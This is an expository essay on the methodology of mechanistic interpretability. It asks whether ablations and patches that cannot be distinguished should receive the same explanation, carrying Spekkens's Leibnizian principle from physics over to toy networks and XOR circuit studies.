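# Must Indistinguishable Experiments on a Neural Network Get the Same Mechanistic Explanation?

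## Mechanisms, probes and ablations

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers examine the calculations inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Developers design the training process, but they do not choose the steps the trained network goes through and mostly do not know them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes research into how a model solves a whole class of problems, which is the focus of this field, from other interpretability work on why a model made one particular decision.

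Researchers either read the numbers inside a running network, or overwrite some of them and record what happens to the output. Sometimes two such experiments are given different explanations even though they agree on everything anyone measures, and the puzzle is whether that can be right. In physics, the Leibnizian principle rules out the analogous move. It says that a theory should not posit a real difference between situations that are indistinguishable in principle, and Spekkens (2019) defends it in *The ontological identity of empirical indiscernibles*.

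### Inside a network

A network is a calculation in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes with it and hands on another list. The numbers at an internal point, for one particular input, are the activations at that point. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running list instead of replacing it, and researchers call that running list the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the update at each layer as

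new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention carries information between the words of a text through several parallel units called heads. The feed-forward part works on each word position separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final stream is the input's starting numbers plus every component's contribution, and it makes sense to ask how large each contribution is.

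An invented network with two numbers in its stream can illustrate the experiments. It accepts only two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", a pair taken from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Component A adds twice the first number to the second. Component B then adds half of the second number to that same number. The output is the final value of the second number, and a positive value means "Rome" while a negative one means "Paris".

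| Prompt | Start | After A | After B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | 3, Rome |
| Louvre | (−1, 0) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | −3, Paris |

Here, a mechanism is the set of internal parts and causal interactions that produce a behaviour. An explanation is a claim about which mechanism is at work, and it covers both what the network computes and where. For example, "A looks up the city and B strengthens the answer" is an explanation of the toy network. Swapping the two letters would give the right operations in the wrong places. Sharkey and colleagues describe some researchers as starting from a component and asking what its role is, and others as starting from a role or concept and looking for the component that fills it.

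*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds the condition that a mechanistic claim must concern the computation that the unmodified model uses. Every experiment that overwrites part of the computation modifies the model, so applying its results to the unmodified model always requires an argument.

### Probes: what is readable

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on inputs with known labels, save the activations at a chosen point and fit the classifier to predict the labels from them. A linear probe only multiplies the activations by fitted weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. They then measure the probe's accuracy on examples not used to fit it. High accuracy supports the claim that the property is readable, or decodable, at that point.

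A probe can accurately read a property from a network's activations even if the network does not use that property. In the toy network, a probe on the first number of the final stream can distinguish the Colosseum from the Louvre every time. But that number is left over from an earlier step, and replacing it at that stage does not change the output, which depends only on the second number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns of such leftovers, and of probes that detect something merely correlated with the property or are flexible enough to succeed by exploiting noise. It recommends also training the same kind of probe on random labels and reporting how far accuracy on the real labels exceeds accuracy on the random ones. Low accuracy is weak evidence that the network does not use the property, because the probe may be too simple for the form in which the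 network stores it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe at some layer predicts refusal, researchers may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it.

### Ablations: what is necessary

An ablation overwrites a component's activation to remove its contribution, then lets the rest of the calculation run. Researchers record the change in the output. If the behaviour gets reliably worse, they call the component necessary for it. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance with the component ablated to normal performance. Setting A's contribution to zero on the Colosseum prompt reduces the output from 3 to 0, which gives a necessity score of 1. Doing the same to B reduces the output only to 2, which gives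 a score of one third.

Researchers can also replace a component's activation with its average over some reference set of inputs (mean ablation) or with its activation on a different input (resample ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that these alternatives are used because zero isn't inherently a neutral state for a component, so zero ablation may put the network in a state it never normally reaches. The choice of replacement can change the result. Zero ablation leaves the toy network undecided between the cities, but replacing A's contribution on the Colosseum prompt with its contribution on the Louvre prompt gives an output of −3, so the network answers "Paris". This also happens in real models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

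Even a clean result showing that a component is necessary, as *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines necessity, does not establish what information the component carries or why the model needs it. A small effect also does not prove that a component is unused. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little in an ordinary run but take over when an ablation disables the head that normally does the task. They cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the ablation showed only the remaining 30% of the original component's contribution.

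### Patches: what is sufficient

In activation patching, the researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect. They run the network on the first prompt and save its activations, then run it on the second while overwriting one activation with the saved one. They measure how far the output moves from the second prompt's normal output towards the first's, and repeat this for every component of interest.

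The evidence from patching depends on which prompt supplies the saved activation. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt does not. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, is the same as resample ablation. It shows which changes break the behaviour, which is evidence about what is necessary for it. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, or denoising, shows which activations restore the behaviour and are therefore sufficient for it.

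Noising and denoising can reveal different components. Suppose a component produces the right answer only if two earlier components both send it the right signal. Noising either earlier component breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other's signal is still wrong. If the later component needs only one right signal, denoising either earlier component restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it. A researcher who ran only one kind of patch would miss components in one of these cases.

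In the toy network, copying A's Colosseum contribution into the Louvre run changes the second number to 2. B then adds 1, and the output is 3, the full "Rome" answer. Copying B's contribution instead moves the output from −3 to −1, a third of the way to 3. A is therefore sufficient to restore the answer, but not to produce all of it alone, because B was still running and responded to the new value. With B set to zero, A yields only 2 on the Colosseum prompt. The term "sufficiency" is used both for restoring the answer while B is running and for producing it without B.

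Neither shows that A is *the* mechanism. Joshi and colleagues point out that a component can be sufficient while other routes would serve equally well. They are also stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda about necessity. They treat it as a claim about what would have happened on a specific input, and an average effect over many prompts does not establish it unless the researcher also specifies what stays fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists further assumptions that patching studies tend to leave unstated, including that the patch does not activate a parallel route that was inactive in the ordinary run.

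Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the experiments supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings, and some of the verbs they flagged may just be conventional.

### Circuits

Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that they think work together to produce a behaviour. One automatic search method, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It patches each connection in turn and discards it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the connection and moves on to those that feed into it. This takes a separate run for each connection. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass that computes gradients, but it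 treats the network's response as linear.

The diagram that either kind of search produces still has to be tested for faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces what the full network does. The usual test replaces the activations outside the circuit with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour remains. In the toy network, a circuit consisting of A alone keeps two thirds of the Colosseum output. By Barez and colleagues' estimate, real circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and few are small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Papers also disagree on how much of the behaviour a circuit must reproduce. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the model that can fully recreate its input-output behaviour on its own, while Barez and colleagues require only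 that the circuit's parts jointly contribute to the behaviour.

A good faithfulness score supports the claim that a circuit is sufficient, for one set of prompts and one kind of replacement. It does not show that the circuit is the smallest sufficient one, or the only one.

### Procedures and two meanings of context

"Ablate A" does not fully specify an experiment, since it can produce an output of either 0 or −3. A procedure is an experiment that fully specifies the inputs, the place in the network, the reading or change made there, and what the researcher records. For patching, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) specifies the pair of prompts, the set of components to restore, and the population of tests over which the reported score is averaged. Two procedures are indistinguishable when their recorded results agree, within a stated tolerance, on every input and measurement in a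 stated set.

Whether two things are indistinguishable depends heavily on the stated set of tests. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet reveals it at once.

The idea of a procedure as a list of laboratory instructions comes from physics, as does the troublesome word "context". Spekkens (2005), in *Contextuality for preparations, transformations and unsharp measurements*, groups together all procedures that yield the same statistics, and defines a procedure's context as whatever can vary without taking it out of its group. For example, one can test whether light is vertically polarised with a sheet of polaroid, which lets only such light through, or with a crystal that splits the light into two beams. The two devices give the same statistics for every way of preparing the light, so the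 choice of device is part of the context. The angle of the device is not, because turning it changes the results. *Warring Contextualities* (2026) still uses the word this way.

In interpretability, context usually means the inputs, question and comparison a researcher uses when running a procedure, and changing it normally changes the results. Heimersheim and Nanda show that what patching finds depends on the choice of prompts. Patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre locates the parts of a model that handle the landmark, while patching between an English prompt and its Italian translation locates the parts that handle language. Barez and colleagues also separate circuits for a single prompt from circuits for a whole task. So when an interpretability researcher reports that a mechanism depends on context, they may mean only that the model uses different parts for different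 inputs. In Spekkens's sense, the claim would mean that the mechanism varies even though no result does.

### Two ablations with one result

One ablation of A in the toy network sets A's contribution to zero. Another sets it to A's average over the two prompts, which is also zero because A contributes 2 on one and −2 on the other. The instructions differ, but on each prompt both ablations produce the same numbers in the rest of the network and an output of 0. By Spekkens's definition, the choice between zero and the average is context.

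Someone might explain the first ablation by saying that A passes the city to B and only B's contribution reaches the output, and the second by saying that A supplies the answer itself and B strengthens it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these arrangements mediation and amplification, and note that patching whole components does not distinguish them. Path patching does, because it changes what one component sends to a single chosen recipient and leaves its other connections alone. Setting only the signal from A to B to zero lowers the Colosseum output from 3 to 2, so A must be supplying 2 directly. Under mediation the output would have fallen to 0, so the toy network is a case of amplification.

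Two incompatible explanations fitted the evidence equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination, until a finer experiment, the path patch, decided between them. The write-up also assigns different mechanisms to two ablations that do exactly the same thing to the network, and no experiment can fix that fault. If the average had counted the Colosseum prompt three times for each Louvre prompt, it would have been 1 and the ablated Colosseum output would have been 1.5. The second explanation would then at least have had a different result to account for. In a large language model, two procedures seldom agree this completely. They agree to within some tolerance, on the prompts and measurements that somebody has tried. But if two procedures do agree on everything that anyone could record, what could justify giving them different mechanisms?

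## A rule from physics: no difference without a possible observation

Gottfried Leibniz discussed a version of this question in his letters to Samuel Clarke, who defended Isaac Newton's view that space exists independently of the things in it. If Newton was right, the whole universe could drift through space at a steady speed, and nobody could notice because the distances between objects would stay the same. Clarke answered that a ship can move without a passenger noticing. Leibniz agreed that motion can go unobserved, but held that it must be possible for someone to observe it. People on the shore can see the ship move, but nobody can stand outside the universe to see it move.

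Spekkens turns the argument into a rule for building theories, the Leibnizian principle. Under this rule, physicists should reject a theory that treats two situations as different when no possible observation could distinguish them, and look for another theory in which they are the same. The theory being tested determines which observations are possible, so it isn't enough that two situations look alike through today's instruments.

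### Einstein's magnet and conductor

Albert Einstein opened his 1905 paper on special relativity with a magnet and a loop of wire. Physicists then believed in the ether, a medium that defined absolute rest. If the loop is at rest in the ether and the magnet moves past it, the changing magnetic field at the loop produces an electric field, which drives a current around the wire. If the magnet is at rest and the loop moves, no electric field arises near the magnet. Instead, the steady magnetic field pushes directly on the charges moving with the wire, and a current again flows.

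The current is the same whenever the magnet and loop move at the same relative speed. The old theory therefore gave two mechanisms for one observable result, and the choice between them depended on which object was truly at rest, even though no observation could reveal this. Einstein treated this as a fault in the theory. Special relativity drops absolute rest and keeps only relative motion.

### Noncontextuality

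Many experiments yield only probabilities, and Spekkens had already proposed a related requirement for them in 2005. A researcher prepares a system by procedure P and measures it by procedure M, and p(k | P, M) is the probability of outcome k. To explain these probabilities, a model supposes that the system has some real state, λ, whether or not anyone looks. Preparation P produces state λ with probability μ(λ | P), and measurement M gives outcome k in that state with probability ξ(k | M, λ). Adding up over all the possible states must recover the observed probabilities:

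p(k | P, M) = Σ μ(λ | P) × ξ(k | M, λ)

Two preparations are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible measurement. The model is noncontextual for preparations if it gives equivalent preparations the same distribution μ over real states. Measurements have a similar definition, and so do transformations, which are procedures that change the system between preparation and measurement. Two transformations are equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for every combination of preparation and measurement. Ablations and patches are most like transformations, because they change the computation in the middle of a run.

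For example, one light source might emit vertically and horizontally polarised photons at random, half of each, and another might do the same with photons polarised at 45 degrees to the left and to the right. No measurement of polarisation can distinguish the two sources, so in a noncontextual model both must produce the same mixture of real states.

Spekkens proved that no model of this form can meet the requirement for all of quantum theory. A sceptic could take that as a reason to drop the requirement, and the proof at least shows that the requirement isn't a truth of logic. Spekkens would rather give up this way of modelling real states. *A mathematical framework for operational fine tunings* (2023) also treats the conflict as a problem to solve, and proposes that physicists either find a mechanism that makes different states look alike or develop a new framework in which the conflict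 doesn't arise.

### The case for the rule

Spekkens defends the Leibnizian principle as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the facts. If no measurement can distinguish two situations, the hypothesis that they are the same situation fully explains why, whereas a theory that treats them as different must also explain why the effects of the difference cancel in every possible measurement. Pusey (2018) draws the same inference about preparations, arguing that the most natural explanation of a "distinction without a difference" is that there is no distinction.

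Einstein used this kind of inference to explain why all bodies fall at the same rate, a fact for which Newton's theory offers no deeper reason. In Newton's theory, standing in a uniform gravitational field is different from accelerating through empty space, yet an observer in a closed lift cannot tell which is happening. If the two situations are physically the same, equal falling becomes, in Einstein's phrase, "a matter of course", because the floor of the accelerating lift reaches all objects released from the same height at once.

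The rule allows hidden things if they make a difference to what can be observed. Spekkens adapts Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. One prisoner proposes that solid objects cast the shadows, and that their three-dimensional shapes explain the patterns. A second adds that each object has a colour, which makes no difference to any shadow. The rule allows the unseen shapes but rules out the colours.

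### Objections

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton link the principle to verificationism, the largely abandoned doctrine that a statement is meaningless if no observation could test it. Spekkens replies that the principle makes a weaker claim. Einstein, for example, understood the idea of absolute rest, which a verificationist would call meaningless, but thought that a theory containing it explained the evidence badly.

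Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, grants that undetectable facts should make a physicist uncomfortable, and that a theory without them is preferable if all else is equal. But he sees no reason why humans should be able to observe everything real. Spekkens answers that the principle concerns what any system inside the universe could detect, however advanced, rather than what humans can detect. This resolves the objection about human limits, but Maudlin could raise the same objection about the limits of every possible observer. Spekkens would then have only the inference to the best explanation, which makes undetectable differences implausible but doesn't show that they cannot exist.

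Other objections concern the experiments themselves. Schmid, Selby and Spekkens (2025), in *Addressing some common objections to generalized noncontextuality*, consider a divided box with gas on one side only. When the divider is removed, the gas fills the box and ends at the same temperature and pressure whichever side it started on, but the positions and speeds of its particles differ. The two preparations therefore have different real states behind them, but they aren't equivalent, despite appearances, because Newtonian mechanics allows an extremely difficult but possible measurement of every particle's position and speed, from which one could calculate where the gas began. An ablation study that compares only a model's final accuracy has much the same weakness as a study of the gas that measures only temperature and pressure, since both can miss differences that other measurements would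 reveal.

Experimenters seldom know that they have tried enough measurements. Schmid and colleagues want a set of measurements whose results determine the results of every other measurement, and they regard the possibility that a set is incomplete as the most serious loophole in tests of noncontextuality. Each failed search for a measurement that would disprove an equivalence is evidence for the equivalence, but a later experiment may still find one.

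They also answer the opposite objection, that no two procedures are ever equivalent because the laboratory notebook records which one the researcher used. They reply that equivalence is relative to a system. Two ways of preparing a photon are equivalent if no measurement *on the photon* can distinguish them, whatever the notebook contains. Likewise, an interpretability experiment's script may contain "replace with zero" or "replace with the average", but the script isn't part of the network.

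Real procedures also never match exactly. Schmid and colleagues offer three remedies. The first is to calculate what random mixtures of the procedures would give and choose mixtures that match exactly, although this adds noise. The second is to work out which exact relations hold among the procedures as performed, and derive the requirement's consequences from those. The third is to find all the theories that fit the data and check whether each one allows a noncontextual model.

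Hofer-Szabó poses a more awkward challenge in *Operational equivalence and causal structure*, arguing that it matters which of several equivalent measurements a researcher chooses. The argument draws on the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals are strictly two concepts. Hofer-Szabó describes two sets of experiments on pairs of photons. In the first, the researcher measures the left photon at one of two angles and the right photon at one of two angles, and can do both at once. In the second, a single measurement on the whole pair replaces each combination of angles, and its four outcomes have the same probabilities as before. The researcher can perform only one of these whole-pair measurements on any given pair.

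Hofer-Szabó builds different causal models for the two sets of measurements, even though their statistics match. In the model for the separate measurements, the choice of angle on the left influences the outcome on the right. The model for the whole-pair measurements has just one choice and one outcome, so it has no separate sides for an influence to connect. Hofer-Szabó concludes that a causal explanation depends on which measurements a researcher can carry out together, as well as on their results.

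This doesn't refute the Leibnizian principle, because a researcher can find out that the two sets of experiments differ in what can be combined with what. Schmid and colleagues hold a compatible view. They judge noncontextuality relative to a causal structure, and they warn that treating several steps as one can hide some of noncontextuality's consequences. But Hofer-Szabó's argument shows that comparing procedures one at a time can miss a real difference. Suppose that head X in a network normally supplies an answer, head Y is its backup, and head Z does nothing. Removing only X or only Z leaves the output unchanged. If the researcher also removes Y, the answer disappears when X is gone but survives when Z is gone.

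### The rule for neural networks

Carrying the rule over to networks takes a set of inputs D, a set of measurements R and a tolerance e. Let r(x, i) be the value of measurement r when a researcher applies procedure i to input x. Procedures i and j are indistinguishable, relative to D, R and e, when

|r(x, i) − r(x, j)| ≤ e for every input x in D and every measurement r in R.

If they are, an explanation based on those measurements must be the same for i and j. It cannot include the claim that they acted on different mechanisms or broke the same mechanism in different ways. R may include internal activations as well as outputs. Because of cases like the three heads, it should also include measurements made after a further intervention.

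The condition applies to each input separately because averages can hide differences. If an ablation raises a score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average effect is zero, the same as that of an ablation that does nothing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* points out that a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output. An interpretability researcher can therefore compare these values directly for a single input, instead of comparing probabilities over many runs as a quantum physicist must.

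Researchers with full access to a network can read everything in it, so two procedures that agree on every possible measurement must leave the same numbers throughout the rest of the calculation, as the zero and average ablations did in the toy network. Nothing like Spekkens's theorem about quantum theory prevents researchers from treating such procedures alike. The complete list of activations under each procedure already describes them alike, though it is far too long to serve as an explanation. Anyone who gives the two procedures different mechanisms has added a difference that isn't in that description, and could leave it out.

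Nobody seems to have applied Spekkens's requirement to interpretability by name, so this version of the rule is this report's own adaptation and has no standing in the field. The nearest work uses related terms or mathematics for other purposes. In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) discuss contextuality and mechanistic interpretability together. They gave separate copies of a language model different personas, such as a surgeon or a bus driver, and asked them to interpret ambiguous words such as "bank" and "bat". They combined the answers into a score from quantum physics that should stay between −2 and 2 if every answer has a fixed value independent of the other settings. The score fell outside that range in 577 of 1,621 test configurations, and they concluded that no fixed assignment of meanings to a model's internal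 states can fully account for how it interprets language.

A persona is part of the input, however, and different inputs can produce different results. The experiment does not compare procedures that agree on everything, so it cannot show whether such procedures need the same explanation. It also does not show that anything inside the network is undetermined until somebody measures it, since the activations have definite values whether or not anyone records them.

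In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) use the mathematics of quantum states to describe how activations encode predictions about the text to come. *k-Contextuality as a Heuristic for Memory Separations in Learning* (2025) uses contextuality to estimate how much memory a learning task requires. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) examines whether descriptions of a network's features that work for particular groups of inputs can be combined into one that works for all of them. Within interpretability, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats circuits as equivalent when they share an interpretation, but it does not compare experiments.

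### A number that nothing reads

Suppose a network computes a hidden vector (a, b) and outputs 3a. One procedure sets a to zero, and another sets both a and b to zero. The table below shows the results for an input that produces the vector (2, 5). The last column shows what would happen if a later layer also added b to the output.

| Procedure | Hidden vector | Output 3a | Output 3a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
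| No change | (2, 5) | 6 | 11 |
| Set a to zero | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 |
| Set both to zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Someone who records only the output 3a cannot distinguish the two ablations on any input, so it would be a mistake for them to explain the first as removing the signal in a and the second as breaking some cooperation between a and b. For them, b is like the colours in the cave because it has no effect on what they observe. An interpretability researcher, however, can also record the hidden vector, which is (0, 5) in one case and (0, 0) in the other, so the two ablations are distinguishable.

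The recording shows that b survives the first ablation but not the second, which justifies different claims about what information remains in the vector. It still doesn't support the explanation based on cooperation, because it gives no reason to think that b helps produce the output. If a later layer does read b, as in the last column, the outputs are 5 and 0, and a researcher has evidence that b contributes. The measurement that distinguishes two procedures has to be relevant to the particular difference claimed in the explanation.

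### When close enough is not the same

Suppose that three ablations reduce a model's score by 0.00, 0.04 and 0.08, and that the tolerance is 0.05. The first ablation is indistinguishable from the second, and the second from the third. But the first and third differ by more than the tolerance, so approximate equivalence is not transitive.

If every matching pair had to get the same explanation, all three would have to get the same one, including two that the experiment can distinguish. A longer chain of small steps could link an ablation that does nothing to one that destroys the behaviour. Exact equivalence doesn't have this problem, so Spekkens can sort procedures into groups and require one representation for each group.

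Grouping by hand doesn't help much. If every member of a group must be within 0.05 of every other, the middle ablation could go with either neighbour, and the data don't determine which. Fixed bands can separate ablations with nearly equal effects, such as 0.049 and 0.051. The physicists' remedy of mixing procedures fails here too. Running the first ablation on a random half of the trials and the third on the other half gives an average effect of 0.04, the same as the second. But if each ablation has the same effect on every input, single runs show 0.00 or 0.08 and never 0.04, so anyone who records them can identify the mixture.

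So the rule has to be weaker when it allows a tolerance. It applies to one pair at a time, and a gap smaller than the tolerance does not count as evidence for two mechanisms, though other evidence might still support them. Anyone who uses the rule also has to justify the tolerance and show that the results fall within it, which takes a statistical test of equivalence, not just a failure to find a difference.

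### Three possible verdicts

When researchers explain two apparently equivalent procedures differently, or explain the same results in incompatible ways, the procedures may turn out to be distinguishable because some input, internal recording or combination of interventions gives results that differ by more than the tolerance. Different explanations may then be justified, provided that the new result supports the difference they describe. Reading b from the output provided that support, but merely recording b did not.

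An explanation may instead draw an empty distinction. It gives different mechanisms to procedures that agree on everything relevant, and it identifies no further measurement on which they would differ. Under the Leibnizian principle this is a mistake, and the distinction should be dropped. If the comparison covered only some of the possible measurements, a proponent can still overturn this verdict by finding one on which the procedures differ.

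Rival explanations may also fit equally well. Suppose one researcher says a network stores a fact in an early layer and another says it uses a later one. Both accounts predict all the results so far, and neither breaks the rule, because each gives equivalent procedures the same explanation. The rule counts against a theory when something within it could vary without any observable consequence. Spekkens is explicit that it doesn't deny underdetermination in general. Whether a behaviour has only one correct explanation is a separate question, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examine for circuits.

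It can be hard to tell an empty distinction from a real rivalry. Pilot-wave theory, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions, has several versions that disagree about what is real but predict the same results in every ordinary experiment. Spekkens sees these as one theory with an idle part that its supporters can set as they please, and counts the surplus of versions against the whole approach. But Spekkens has more sympathy for the physicist Antony Valentini, who looks for unusual conditions under which the versions would make different predictions. Likewise, we should merge two explanations of a network if they differ only in a part that could never affect any result. But if they disagree about which numbers the network computes or where it uses them, both remain possible until someone finds an experiment on which their predictions differ.

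## A small XOR network with thousands of valid explanations

XOR is a function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has only four possible inputs, so a researcher can test an XOR network on all of them. If the network is small enough, they can also list every circuit inside it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did both. When two explanations in their study fit equally well, untested inputs can't be the reason.

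### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

Nobody can check every algorithm against every part of a large network, so researchers either find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, or start from a candidate algorithm and look for the neurons that carry out its steps. Méloux and colleagues call these approaches "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

Both strategies can produce several explanations that fit equally well. One may find several circuits that reproduce the behaviour, and several interpretations that fit each circuit. The other may find several algorithms that match the network, and several places where the same algorithm matches. Two explanations conflict if they disagree about where the computation happens or what is computed. For example, "These two neurons compute OR and AND" conflicts with the same claim about two other neurons if each claim is meant to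 be a complete explanation.

Méloux and colleagues started with the possible circuits of a small trained XOR network and found 85 that gave the right answer on all four inputs. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and kept the interpretations consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500.

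To search from the algorithm side, they matched the steps of an algorithm to groups of neurons and swapped activations between runs on different inputs. If a match is right, each swap should change the output as the algorithm implies. The share of swaps that do this is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 minimal mappings with perfect accuracy, so even a perfect score on this causal test didn't single out one explanation. The two lists count different things, so the drop from 45,500 to 159 doesn't measure how much stricter the swap test is.

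Larger networks had many more valid explanations. Training one network on several Boolean functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because neurons that one function doesn't use are then used by another. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

### Two readings of the same neurons

A circuit small enough to work through by hand can already have two incompatible interpretations. Call the inputs x and y. Neuron h computes x − y, and neuron k computes y − x. The last step adds up the positive activations and ignores the negative ones:

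output = max(h, 0) + max(k, 0)

A logic gate is either on or off, but h and k each take three values, so describing them as gates requires choosing a cut-off. Explanation A uses a cut-off of 0.5, so a neuron is on only when its activation is 1. Explanation B uses −0.5, so a neuron is on when its activation is 0 or 1.

| x, y | h | k | Output | Neurons on in A | Neurons on in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
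| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither | both |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | k | k |
| 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | h | h |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither | both |

According to A, h computes "x and not y", k computes "y and not x", and the last step is an OR gate. According to B, h computes "x or not y", k computes "y or not x", and the last step is a NAND gate, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1. Both explanations are correct on every row. A researcher who has read both neurons on every input still cannot choose between them.

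However, A and B predict different outputs if we run the network on (0, 0), where h and k are both 0, and replace h with −1, its value on (0, 1). In A, h is off at both 0 and −1, so the output should stay 0. In B, h is on at 0 and off at −1, so the output should change to 1. The network's last step gives max(−1, 0) + max(0, 0) = 0, as A predicts.

Suppose the last step had instead added the sizes of the negative activations, as max(−h, 0) + max(−k, 0). The table's first four columns would not change, but the same swap would give 1, and B would be right. Whether A or B is right depends on how the last step uses the two neurons, and even a complete record of ordinary runs does not show that. In a network this simple, one could also find it out by reading the formula.

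We can also describe A by calling a neuron "off" when its activation is 1 and "on" otherwise, and changing the gates to match. Neuron h then computes "not (x and not y)", and the last step becomes NAND. No swap could separate this description from A, because only the names have changed, so under the Leibnizian principle the two are the same explanation. A count of valid gate assignments can include both renamings and real rivals, so 45,500 interpretations need not mean 45,500 possible mechanisms. But A and B are real rivals, and two are enough to cause the problem.

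### Subcircuits 34 and 44

"Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, tests the circuits in one XOR network in increasingly demanding ways to see whether a single one does best. The network has two small hidden layers of tanh neurons, whose activations level off at −1 and 1. The researchers numbered its subcircuits according to which neurons they keep. Several were perfect on the four inputs, and many of these did not contain one another, so they weren't all the same small circuit with extra parts. The two leading candidates were subcircuits 34 and 44.

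The researchers first compared outputs alone. The network produces a score, which counts as 1 if positive and 0 if negative, so two subcircuits can give the same answers with different scores. When they added noise to the inputs, every subcircuit sometimes disagreed with the full network. On the input (0, 0), the scores of subcircuit 34 seemed to follow the network's less closely than those of subcircuit 44, yet subcircuit 34 gave the same answer as the network more often. They then tried inputs far outside the normal range, such as (0, 10), which should still give 1. These inputs didn't distinguish the two subcircuits either.

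They also retrained the network without noise, which left its behaviour between and beyond the four inputs largely unconstrained. The subcircuits then differed more, but none was best overall. Subcircuit 44 handled noise better than subcircuit 47, but 47 did better on the distant inputs. Some subcircuits even beat the full network under noise, which is odd if they are meant to explain that network.

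In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks with exactly the same relation between input and output at a chosen delay. In one, four noisy units feed back into each other, and in the other, the signal passes along a chain in one direction. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the networks apart, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

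In the LessWrong series, the researchers next overwrote individual neurons that a subcircuit shares with the full network and checked whether both outputs changed in the same way. With values from the normal range, subcircuit 34 followed the network slightly more closely than subcircuit 44. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because tanh neurons level off and hide the differences.

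They also overwrote neurons outside the subcircuit, which should make no difference if the subcircuit is the whole explanation. Using normal values had little effect, but every subcircuit failed when the values were extreme. That failure is hard to interpret because the network never produces such values in an ordinary run. Subcircuit 34 had the best average across the four kinds of test, but its lead was too small to convince the researchers.

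The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the whole subcircuit as one component and everything else as its environment. The researchers copied either the subcircuit or its environment between a clean run and a corrupted run, and computed four scores on the four ideal inputs.

| Score | Copied part | Copied into | A good subcircuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | clean subcircuit | corrupted run | restores the answer | tie |
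| Necessity | corrupted subcircuit | clean run | destroys the answer | tie |
| Completeness | clean environment | corrupted run | was needed, so the answer stays lost | 34 highest |
| Independence | corrupted environment | clean run | keeps the answer anyway | 34 highest |

The sufficiency and independence experiments both combine a clean subcircuit with a corrupted environment, but they can give different results, presumably because only the copied part is held fixed. Fixing the subcircuit's activations prevents it from responding to its surroundings. If the environment is fixed instead, the subcircuit keeps computing, and the corrupted input it receives may disrupt it. The two experiments are therefore distinguishable, and the difference is relevant to whether the subcircuit is the whole mechanism, because a subcircuit that needs clean input from outside is not.

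This is reasonable evidence, in one network, for choosing 34's neurons over 44's. It matters less to someone who only wants a circuit that can perform the task, since both can. It also doesn't show which connections between those neurons matter. The researchers had initially set that question aside by giving each subcircuit as many connections as possible. When they returned to it, the leading variants of 34 with different connections all had the same scores, and in some pairs neither variant contained the other.

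The post suggests that methods based on activations may have reached a limit here, and proposes looking at the network's weights next. But equal scores on four inputs don't make the variants equivalent. They differ on which connections belong to the mechanism, and a researcher can cut a single connection in the full network and record the change in its raw score. Until somebody does that, it is premature to call the difference between the variants meaningless.

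### When fewer circuits qualify

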